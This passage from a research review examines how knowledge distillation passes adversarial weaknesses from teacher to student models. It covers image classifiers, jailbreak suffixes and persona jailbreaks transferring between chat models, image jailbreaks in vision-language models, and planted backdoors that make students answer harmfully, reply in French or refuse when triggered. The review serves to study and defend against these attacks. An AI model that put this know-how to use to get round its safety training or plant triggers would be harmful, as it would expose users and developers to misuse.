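| VGG13 to VGG8 | 42.4% | +9.5 | +7.4 | +12.3 |
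| ResNet50 to MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | +6.8 | +7.3 | +9.5 |

For the first pair, 48–52% of the images that fooled the ResNet50 also fooled its distilled students. That is 4 to 8 points more than for students trained without distillation, so 85–91% of the transfer would be expected without it. With about 4,200 images, the 95% margin of error on each difference is roughly 2 points if the two counts are treated as independent samples. Ojha and colleagues trained only two students for each setting, and the two that matched the ResNet50's probabilities differed noticeably. The excess is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

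The effect was larger in some other pairs, reaching 17.5 points on ImageNet and 31.4 on CIFAR-100, where the rate was double the control's. Both results came from matching a middle layer, but that method also produced the smallest effect among the ImageNet pairs without a Transformer, so no method was consistently best at passing on the teacher's weaknesses.

Two checks support the view that students pick up something specific from their teachers. Ojha and colleagues first chose distilled students that were no more accurate than the control. The teacher's adversarial images still fooled these students more often than the control, so better accuracy cannot explain the excess. In the second check, they tested the VGG11 students of the VGG19 teacher on images made to fool an unrelated ResNet18. These images fooled the control 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5–70.7%, so distillation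 had made the students only slightly easier to fool in general. Subtracting this increase leaves a teacher-specific excess of 5.9, 15.8 or 6.7 points, depending on the method.

In the same check, images made on the unrelated ResNet18 fooled the control VGG11 69% of the time, compared with 62% for images made on VGG19. Training VGG11 to match VGG19's probabilities raised the VGG19 figure to just under 70%. After distillation, the teacher was therefore no better a proxy for its student than a network with no special link to it.

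Distilling a vision Transformer into a ResNet18 made the students slightly more accurate but produced almost no excess, which Ojha and colleagues attribute to the difference between the two architectures. Representation similarity rose when they distilled a ResNet50 into a ResNet18, but stayed low in most layers when the teacher was Swin, another vision Transformer. A student can evidently learn to give better answers from a teacher without processing images in the same way.

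These experiments also show that fidelity can understate a link. The ResNet18 students of VGG19 agreed with their teacher on 76.5–78.4% of ordinary photographs, hardly more than the control's 75.6%, but they shared 7 to 13 percentage points more of its adversarial failures than the control did. The difference in agreement was larger on photographs redrawn in unusual styles, where the students agreed with the teacher on 27–31% and the control on 21.7%. On ordinary photographs, the correct label already leads the control to agree with the teacher most of the time, so distillation has less room to increase agreement.

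### Why robustness is harder to inherit

Students can inherit their teachers' robustness to ordinary changes to a picture, as well as some of their weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours. It then gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a control ResNet18. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, although it had never trained on altered colours itself. When the teacher had not trained on them, the student reached 74.0%. About 8 of the 11 points the student gained over the control therefore came from the teacher's training on altered colours.

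Resistance to adversarial attacks transfers much less easily. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet50 trained on attacked ImageNet photographs into a ResNet18. They then attacked each model directly, changing each pixel by less than one brightness level. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly.

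| Model | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, the robust teacher | 63.1% | 59.4% |
| ResNet18 with no teacher | 68.7% | 2.0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary distillation | 66.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, distillation with matched gradients | 54.2% | 37.5% |

Ordinary distillation passed on none of the teacher's robustness here. It passed on some on CIFAR-10, where the teacher was a robust WideResNet and the student a small MobileNetV2. When attacks could change each pixel by one brightness level, the distilled student classified 42.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 7.4% for a MobileNetV2 with no teacher and 82.4% for the teacher. At eight levels, the three scores fell to 6.0%, 0% and 56.7%.

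These results do not conflict with those of Ojha and colleagues, who used a fixed set of images that had already fooled the teacher, whereas Shao and colleagues searched for new attacks on each student. Two models share a weakness if both fail in one common direction, but a model is robust only if it resists changes in every direction that the attack can reach. A student that has copied most of its teacher's behaviour around an image may therefore still have a weak direction of its own. In the linear case, such a direction can be left over from the student's starting weights.

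The correct labels may also add weaknesses. Shao and colleagues trained their students on these labels as well as the teacher's probabilities, and the CIFAR-10 student was more accurate than its teacher on ordinary pictures (92.6% versus 84.9%). The student must have learned something that the teacher did not use, plausibly the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, because the teacher's training on attacked images would have discouraged it from relying on them.

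Shao and colleagues' remedy is to make the student match the teacher's slopes as well as its outputs. With $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ for the two models' losses on the correct label, and $D$ for the mismatch between their probabilities, the student minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_S(x)+\lambda_2\,D(x)+\lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla\ell_S(x)-\nabla\ell_T(x)\big\|,$$

where the $\lambda$s set the weight of each part. In an ideal case, this preserves all of the teacher's robustness. If the two models' scores $f_S$ and $f_T$ match at $x$, their gradients match too, and both change in straight lines within the attack's reach, then

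$$f_S(x+\delta)=f_S(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla f_S(x)=f_T(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla f_T(x)=f_T(x+\delta).$$

The student then resists every attack that the teacher resists, but the published proof of this has a gap. The method matches the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the class scores. With more than two classes, the combined gradients can match even when the separate gradients differ. Real networks are also nonlinear. In practice, the matched student's robustness was 37.5%, compared with 59.4% for its teacher, and there was a large drop in ordinary accuracy.

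Measurements on the CIFAR-10 models fit the explanation. The average distance between the student's and teacher's gradients was 4.1 without distillation, 2.0 with ordinary distillation and 0.6 with matched gradients. Ordinary distillation also halved a measure of how far the student's loss departs from linear. A student of a robust teacher can therefore have both a smoother loss than its control and gradients closer to the teacher's.

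Some of the benefit of matching gradients may not come from the teacher's robustness. When the teacher was an ordinary vision Transformer that classified 24.6% of attacked pictures correctly, its ResNet18 student reached 32.7% with matched gradients and 2.9% without. A student cannot inherit more robustness than its teacher has, so matching gradients probably also makes the student smoother, whatever the teacher passes on. The method also worked with the robust ResNet50 as teacher and a pretrained vision Transformer as student, raising the Transformer's accuracy on attacked pictures from 24.6% to 50.4% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones. The barrier between these architectures in Ojha and colleagues' experiments therefore depends partly on what the student has to match.

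Matching internal activations is another way to pass on robustness. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, also found that matching a robust teacher's outputs was not enough. They trained the student to copy how strongly each of the teacher's internal channels responded to blends of two pictures. They report robustness comparable to that of leading methods without generating adversarial examples during training. The blended pictures may help by showing the student how the teacher behaves between the original training pictures.

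In model extraction, the evidence that students inherit robustness is weaker than it first appears. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) reports that students of robust targets withstood adversarial examples better than students of ordinary targets. But the paper explains that those examples were built to fool the target, so the result may reflect poor transfer to the students rather than resistance to a direct attack. The paper also reports that robust targets are easier to copy. After 15,000 queries to classifiers of house numbers, students agreed with an ordinary target on 57.5% of test pictures and with robust ones on up to 65.8%.

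### What a student reveals about its teacher's training data

A student can also carry traces of the examples on which its teacher trained. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a model's training data included a particular example. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, ran such attacks on students that were not trained on any of the teacher's data. They trained many models with and without each example and checked which group a student's predictions resembled more. Distillation reduced the attack's average success, but for 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. The information reaches the student through the teacher's answers to other pictures. Predictions on ten other pictures were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Only two of the ten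 showed birds, but the others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like. More information leaked when the student's data contained near-duplicates of the teacher's. Removing duplicates therefore helps, but information can still pass through pictures that only share a colour.

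## Jailbreak transfer between language models, measured and induced

Distilled image classifiers share somewhat more of their teachers' failures than control students do. In 2023, researchers suspected a similar effect in language models, but nobody tried to create it until 2025.

### The Vicuna conjecture

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find short, mostly nonsensical suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests. They ran the search on Vicuna, an open chat model, and tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. They reported that the suffixes worked much more often on OpenAI's GPT models than on others. They suggested that this may be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make this a case of jailbreaks transferring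 from a student model to its teacher.

The table shows how often each commercial model complied.

| Target | No suffix | Suffix found on Vicuna | Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

These results can't establish the cause. With the Vicuna suffixes, Google's PaLM-2 complied almost as often as the GPT models, although nothing in the study links it to Vicuna. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies per request from PaLM-2, counting a success if any was harmful, but only one from each of the other models. With one reply per request, PaLM-2's rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 31.7%, so we can't tell whether the GPT models were unusually vulnerable to Vicuna's suffixes.

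The targets also differ in robustness. Claude 2 resisted almost every attack, so the 0% success rate against it is weak evidence about its similarity to Vicuna. Success also depends on which proxy models are used in the search. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco, another open chat model, the success rate against Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%.

A proper test would need a control proxy, made from the same base as Vicuna but trained on some other model's answers. It would also need a second target with no link to either proxy. The effect of training on ChatGPT's answers would then be

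$$\big[T(\text{Vicuna}\to\text{GPT})-T(\text{control}\to\text{GPT})\big]-\big[T(\text{Vicuna}\to\text{other})-T(\text{control}\to\text{other})\big],$$

where $T$ is the transfer rate. The first bracket compares two proxies on one target, so the target's robustness cannot favour either. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general advantage that Vicuna has as a proxy.

Zou and colleagues compared several proxies, including LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Suffixes found on the Claude-trained models had the highest average success against a group of black-box models. But this average doesn't show whether these proxies were especially good against Claude or better against all the targets.

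### Suffixes that did not transfer

Later tests found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used the same search and tested the suffixes, which they call triggers, on 13 open models. Suffixes from the proxies that Zou and colleagues had used did not, on average, increase the share of requests that Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B answered harmfully. Suffixes also did not transfer in either direction between Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat, although the same developer made both.

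This is partly because the attacks were weak. Even a suffix found directly on Llama 2 13B Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, which left little effect to transfer. The models that resisted best had all been trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example answers were much easier to attack, both directly and with suffixes found on other models.

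Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. This fits the conjecture if GPT-3.5 wrote most of the responses Vicuna was trained on. It could also mean that GPT-4 is more robust. Meade and colleagues also warn that OpenAI may have patched its models against such suffixes.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the conjecture. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a teacher built from the same base. The student learned to refuse, giving harmful answers 0.2% of the time across five sets of harmful requests, compared with 0% for the teacher. But the search found effective suffixes for the student within its first few steps, while the teacher was much harder to attack. The student had learned the teacher's refusals but not its resistance to attack, which distilled image classifiers also often fail to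 inherit.

Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 proxies, or groups of proxies, on the teacher, including suffixes from this student. Even the most successful had almost no effect. Sharing a base with the teacher and training on its answers were therefore not enough to make the student a useful proxy. The teacher's resistance to direct attack made any proxy unlikely to succeed, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture about GPT-3.5, which is more vulnerable.

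### Measuring similarity across 20 models

Angell and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts when jailbreaks will transfer. They tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies per prompt from each model, about two million in total. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was, so a reply that did not refuse but contained nothing useful scored low.

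Let $\tilde p$ be a jailbreak prompt, $r_1,\dots,r_{10}$ a model's replies and $J(r_j)$ their scores. Angell and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{strength: }\;\mu(\tilde p)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J(r_j),\qquad \text{success: }\;\delta(\tilde p)=\max_j J(r_j).$$

Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works, while success depends only on the highest-scoring reply. If each reply had a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0, the expected strength would be only 0.1, but at least one of the ten replies would score 1 about 65% of the time. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies included both a score of 0 and a score of 1, so a study that samples a single reply could easily miss a working jailbreak.

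They measured representation similarity using harmless prompts only:

1. They gave a model 10,000 ordinary instructions and recorded its activations at the last token of each, about four-fifths of the way through its layers.
2. For each instruction, they listed the 100 other instructions with the closest activations.
3. They repeated this with a second model and compared the two sets of lists.

If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all instruction–neighbour pairs for the two models, the similarity is

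$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

A similarity of 0.28 means the two lists for an instruction share about 44 of their 100 neighbours on average. Random lists would share about one neighbour, a similarity of 0.005. Because the measure compares only lists of neighbours, it works for models with different vocabularies and numbers of activations.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Their score is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated this score for all 380 ordered pairs of models, then averaged the two directions for each pair.

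No pair of models with high similarity had a low transfer score. Some pairs with low similarity also had high scores, so low similarity on this measure was not a reliable sign that jailbreaks would fail to transfer.

The score measures whether the same jailbreaks tend to be the effective ones on both models, not how many work on both, so it also differs from a transfer rate. It would be 1 even if only five of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, as long as those were the five strongest on the source.

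### What the correlation can establish

Averaging the two directions reduces the 380 ordered pairs to 190, all from the same 20 models. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, which leaves 15 pairs. Three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity at the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably made the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

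A more serious problem is that similar models often share a history. In a February talk about this work, Angell (2026) noted that pairs from the same family were generally more similar, and that such models may have the same training data or be distilled from one another. Angell called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for some other cause. For example, shared data could make two models' activations more alike and separately leave the same gaps in their safety training.

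As a counterexample, an audience member suggested that a Llama model should represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but argued that using harmless prompts also makes the correlation more impressive, because the measure helps predict which jailbreaks work even though it contains no direct information about how a model refuses.

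Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, report that jailbreaks based on a persona transfer far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. They argue that natural language uses representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. Some of the difference could have a simpler explanation, which is that a cipher works only if the target model can decode it. Angell's talk included a disguised request that a model misunderstood and answered harmlessly.

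Other researchers have looked for predictors inside a single model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether suffixes transfer. One is a property of the harmful request without the suffix, so transfer is more likely for some requests than for others. Tan and colleagues used a base model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions. They hypothesize that the jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning push activations out of the regions on which safety training acts. This could explain why two models with similar general representations fail on the same prompts.

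### Making two models more alike

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make models more similar. They chose three pairs from different families, each with a student smaller than its teacher:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

In each pair, the teacher was the target and the student was the proxy. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, the researchers added to the training data 5,120 refusals that the student had written in response to harmful requests.

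Similarity between the Gemma teacher and its Qwen student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the original comparison had a similarity above 0.5.

The researchers then selected the jailbreaks whose strength on the student was at least some threshold $\tau$ and averaged their success on the teacher:

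$$T_\tau=\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{\tilde p\in A_\tau}\delta_{\text{teacher}}(\tilde p),\qquad A_\tau=\{\tilde p:\mu_{\text{student}}(\tilde p)\ge\tau\}.$$

Transfer of the existing 10,329 prompts rose in all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, though modestly in the two smaller pairs. Angell and colleagues also searched for new jailbreaks on each student before and after distillation. Those found after distillation always transferred better, and the improvement was larger for the larger models. However, three pairs are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the particular models.

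They also tried distilling within a family, for example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter one, but this barely changed similarity. They suggest that such models are already about as similar as their capacities allow, since developers often train them on the same data or distil the smaller ones from larger ones. This fits the idea that distillation adds most when two models have little in common beforehand. The control would have been more useful if they had also reported whether transfer changed, because a rise in transfer without a change in similarity would have shown that similarity was not the only cause.

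### Whether the teacher caused the increase

Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity causes greater transfer, but their experiment changed more than similarity. They compared each student only with its own earlier version, with no control student trained on a third model's answers. They therefore can't rule out that fine-tuning on any competent model's answers, together with the added refusals, could have made the student a better proxy for many targets.

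At the talk, someone asked whether a student that had become safer after distillation would also have done so with a different teacher. Angell replied that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the student had learned this from its teacher or whether it was a side effect of fine-tuning.

The safer student was Qwen 2.5 7B. Before distillation, one well-known role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on this model but little effect on its Llama teacher. After distillation, the student began to refuse the jailbreak, so it became more like its teacher by losing a weakness the teacher did not have.

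If distillation taught the student to resist the jailbreaks that the teacher resists, the measured transfer would rise even if the student acquired none of the teacher's weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on a student before distillation. The teacher resists 300 of them completely, and the other 700 have an average success of 0.4 on the teacher. The transfer score, which is the average success of all 1,000 on the teacher, is 0.28. If distillation teaches the student to resist those 300 and changes nothing else, only the other 700 are still strong on the student, and the score rises to 0.4.

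This helps an attacker choosing a proxy, because a larger share of the jailbreaks found on the student now work on the target. It is much weaker evidence for Angell and colleagues' statement that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities, because the added refusals could also have removed some of the student's own weaknesses, whichever model was the teacher. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by reporting how many jailbreaks became newly effective on the student and how many of those already worked on the teacher.

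The newly found jailbreaks avoid part of this problem because the search restarted on each distilled student. But the researchers again kept only jailbreaks that were strong on the student, and did not test them on unrelated models. They also attacked the "best checkpoint" from each training run. If they chose it by how well its jailbreaks transferred, that choice would favour distillation.

The timing of the changes is another reason to doubt that similarity causes transfer. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer curves did not follow this pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it would mean their measure misses some of what affects transfer.

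The choice of prompts may also contribute to the mismatch. The 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity come from the same collection as the 52,000 used for distillation, so the student had already trained on the teacher's answers to them or would do so later in distillation. Similarity might level off on these prompts while the models' responses to unusual prompts, including jailbreaks, continue to change. Measuring similarity on new harmless prompts and on harmful ones would test this.

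The experiment provides good evidence that training a model on a target's harmless answers can make it a better proxy for that target. All three pairs improved, with both existing and new jailbreaks. It provides much less evidence about why, because it lacks a control that would not be difficult to add. In the first pair, for example, the researchers could train a second copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on Gemma's answers, with the same instructions and refusals, and test both students' jailbreaks on Llama and Gemma. If each student did better against its own teacher, general fine-tuning could not explain the difference.

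### Image jailbreaks between vision-language models

Text jailbreaks transfer between some models from different families, but image jailbreaks appear to transfer only between models that are much more closely linked. A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model. A small connector network turns the encoder's output into activations that the language model can process alongside text.

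Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 vision-language models. Each jailbreak was a single image, optimised to make a model comply with many harmful requests. The image always worked on the model it was made for but almost never on any other, whether or not the two shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

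The researchers then tried pairs of models that differed in only one respect. The two models in each pair started with the same encoder, language model and random connector weights. Another language model scored the replies for how harmful and helpful they were, and the attacked models scored about 87.5%.

| Difference between the attacked model and the target | Target's score without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
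|---|---|---|
| Target trained on additional data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Target trained for three passes over the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Target's connector trained alone first | – | no transfer |

Even a few more passes over the same data removed most of the effect. In the last case, the developers trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, instead of training both together from the start. The jailbreak did not transfer after this change, even though the starting weights were identical.

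Transfer became much stronger when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked several models closely related to the target. With eight, the target's score came close to the maximum, except when the target was the model whose connector had trained alone. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model. The researchers say that serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks mostly failed, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

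### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Two of the same researchers later proposed an explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal activations. Their simplest example has a model that computes activations $\phi(x)$ and then a score $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model uses

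$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so both models give exactly the same score on every input. Any attack on the input must therefore affect both equally.

An attack that adds $\delta$ to the activations changes the first model's score by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a rotation and $\delta$ points in the most damaging direction for the first model, the ratio of the two changes is

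$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This is the cosine rule from the theory section applied to activations instead of inputs. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 activations, that is only 0.012. The chance that the second model suffers even a tenth as large an effect, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

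Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the images worked about as well on other networks as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less well. Attacks on internal layers worked on the original networks but rarely transferred. The exceptions mostly came from the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

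The same pattern appeared in eight language models, grouped by their number of activations per token. Each attack inserted optimised activations directly at a model's input instead of adding text. This could jailbreak the model under attack but usually had no effect on the others. The attacks did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, attributes the difference between text and image jailbreaks to the connector. Text enters as discrete tokens, but each model's connector maps images into the language model's activations in its own way. An image jailbreak should therefore transfer only if the two models' connectors produce similar activations, and the researchers report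 transfer in such cases. This would explain why sharing an encoder or a language model was not enough for transfer in the earlier study, and why training the connector separately could stop transfer completely.

To compare text jailbreaks with image jailbreaks, they searched for text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others from a collection Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. Success ranged from 0 to 100% across targets and seemed higher when the source and target had the same language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. Text jailbreaks can clearly transfer between vision-language models, even though image jailbreaks rarely do.

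But the test included no images, so it did not use the encoders and connectors. It essentially compared language models that had been trained further, some of them from the same base. The text and image attacks also used different search methods. The results support the distinction between inputs and activations but do not prove that it accounts for the whole difference.

Attacks on images can also transfer between vision-language systems when their goal is less specific than a jailbreak's. Hu and colleagues made LLaVA worse at answering questions by attacking a CLIP encoder that LLaVA did not use. Their attack only had to disrupt how the model represented the image, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of reply. Untargeted attacks on image classifiers likewise transfer more readily than targeted ones.

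The example with two equivalent models also shows why "representation similarity" needs a precise definition. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the distances between them, so Angell and colleagues' nearest-neighbour measure would give the two models a perfect score of 1. The models would share every text jailbreak, because they give the same outputs, but an attack on one model's activations would almost certainly fail on the other. A high score may therefore help predict whether text jailbreaks will transfer, but it can't guarantee that image jailbreaks will.

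## Experiments that plant a backdoor in the teacher

When a jailbreak works on both a student and its teacher, it is hard to tell whether the student got the weakness from the teacher or already had it. Planting a backdoor in the teacher removes most of this doubt. Experimenters choose a trigger that does not cause a particular behaviour in ordinary models, train a teacher to produce that behaviour in response to the trigger, and distil a student from that teacher on clean data. If the trigger then causes the same behaviour in the student, the student probably learned it from the teacher.

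The experimenters still have to show that the trigger causes the behaviour, because distillation can also make a student misbehave in general. Let $A$ be the share of triggered prompts on which the student shows the behaviour, and $F$ the false trigger rate, the same share for prompts without the trigger. The useful measure is the gap

$$G = A - F.$$

A student that answers 60% of harmful requests when the trigger is present and 5% when it is absent has acquired a backdoor. If the rates are 60% and 58%, the student has only lost its safety training.

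### Rare and common triggers

De Muri and colleagues began with six existing backdoors, each planted in a Llama 2 teacher to make it answer harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 chat model, using soft labels and Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The teachers gave harmful answers to 10–93% of triggered requests, but the students gave them to less than 6%, and no student's gap was larger than 3 points.

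Five of these teachers responded to their triggers less than 40% of the time, so they had only a weak backdoor to pass on. The sixth responded 93% of the time, but its student responded only 2% of the time, so soft labels were not enough to transfer even a strong backdoor. This is probably because the distillation data hardly ever activated the backdoors, as the trigger words appeared in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions at most. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident. In the terms of the theory section, the teacher's training had changed its weights, but the change barely affected its outputs on these inputs.

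De Muri and colleagues then tied backdoors to words that are common in instruction data. Where the backdoor transferred most strongly, a Llama 3 student gave harmful answers to 60% of triggered requests and 6% of the others. Results varied widely, and another Llama 3 student reached only 24% on triggered requests. The researchers also removed every Alpaca instruction that contained one of the trigger words and then put them back in stages. The more of these instructions the student was trained on, the more strongly the backdoor transferred.

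The next table shows their results for other model families. They tested one backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers and another that makes it reply in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers with trigger | Without trigger | French answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
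| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The Qwen student has the highest rate of harmful answers, but much of that comes from a general loss of safety training. The Mistral student did not acquire the harmful backdoor, since the trigger made no difference. It did acquire the French one, with a gap of 65 points, although its teacher came from a different developer. A backdoor can therefore transfer without a shared pretrained base when its trigger words appear in the data.

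An earlier study of text classifiers, *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar contrast between ordinary triggers and triggers chosen to survive distillation. In a test with product reviews, ordinary triggers worked 100% of the time in the teacher but less than 20% of the time in students trained on clean data. The triggers chosen to survive worked 60–99% of the time in nearly all students across five tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting fake news.

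Some of that success may not be inherited from the teacher. Cheng and colleagues chose trigger words already associated with the answer they wanted, and report that these words still had an effect when the teacher had no backdoor. The words may work partly as adversarial examples, which can push a classifier towards the wrong answer without a backdoor. However, success on the product reviews rose from about 50% to 90% as the students relied more on the teacher, so distillation also seems to have contributed.

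### The same backdoor through hard and soft labels

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's flaw fixed and varied how the student learned from the teacher. Their backdoored teachers refused harmless requests when a trigger was present. The researchers trained students on either 3,000 ordinary instructions or 3,000 number sequences, with either hard or soft labels. For each dataset, the hard-label and soft-label students saw the same text, so any difference between them could only come from the teacher's probabilities.

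For comparison with a property that needs no trigger, they also trained teachers on multiple-choice science tests, the graduate-level GPQA and the school-level ARC-Challenge. None of the test questions appeared in the distillation data. The table gives averages for four students, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, and uses the trigger that transferred best.

| Measure | Before distillation | Numbers, hard labels | Numbers, soft labels | Instructions, hard labels | Instructions, soft labels |
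|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals with trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The backdoor transferred well only when students were trained on soft labels for ordinary instructions. Individual students then refused 19–85.5% of prompts with the trigger and only about 5% of prompts without it. Across the four triggers that Mansurov and colleagues tried, refusals averaged 31% with soft labels on instructions and 1.3% with hard labels.

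Average benchmark scores rose with all four methods, but by only 2 to 5 points and not in every student. On ARC-Challenge, most of the gain came from the Qwen models. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the Gemma models had little room to improve. This explanation fits the larger Gemma model, which started at 89.4%, but not the smaller one, which started at 77.8%, well below its teacher's 88.6%. The smaller model's score changed by less than a point with every method.

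To check whether distillation from any teacher would raise the scores, they also distilled the smallest Qwen student from a teacher that had not trained on either test. Students of the test-trained teachers outscored these controls by 1.0–5.1 points on GPQA and 3.5–8.9 points on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge results are more convincing. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so one point is about two questions, and the students began close to the 25% expected from guessing. The GPQA teachers had also trained on the test questions themselves, while the ARC-Challenge teachers had trained on separate ones.

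Even on ARC-Challenge, it is unclear whether the students gained knowledge. The researchers had trained the teachers, but not the control teacher, to answer with a single letter, so the students might instead have become better at multiple-choice questions in general. A comparison with a control teacher trained on an unrelated multiple-choice test could show which happened.

De Muri and colleagues used soft labels, although Mansurov and colleagues describe the experiments as sequence-level distillation, which uses hard labels. The six failed transfers therefore can't be explained by a lack of access to the teacher's probabilities.

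The results for rare triggers also differ between studies. Mansurov and colleagues used one of the same rare triggers with soft labels on instructions, and their students refused 11–42% of triggered prompts. In De Muri's test, the corresponding student gave harmful answers to fewer than 1%. One possible reason is that De Muri's teacher responded to that trigger only 23% of the time, while Mansurov's teachers did so at least 98% of the time. The studies also tested different behaviours. Chat models can already refuse requests, so a small change may be enough to make a student refuse more often, whereas answering a harmful request goes against its safety training.

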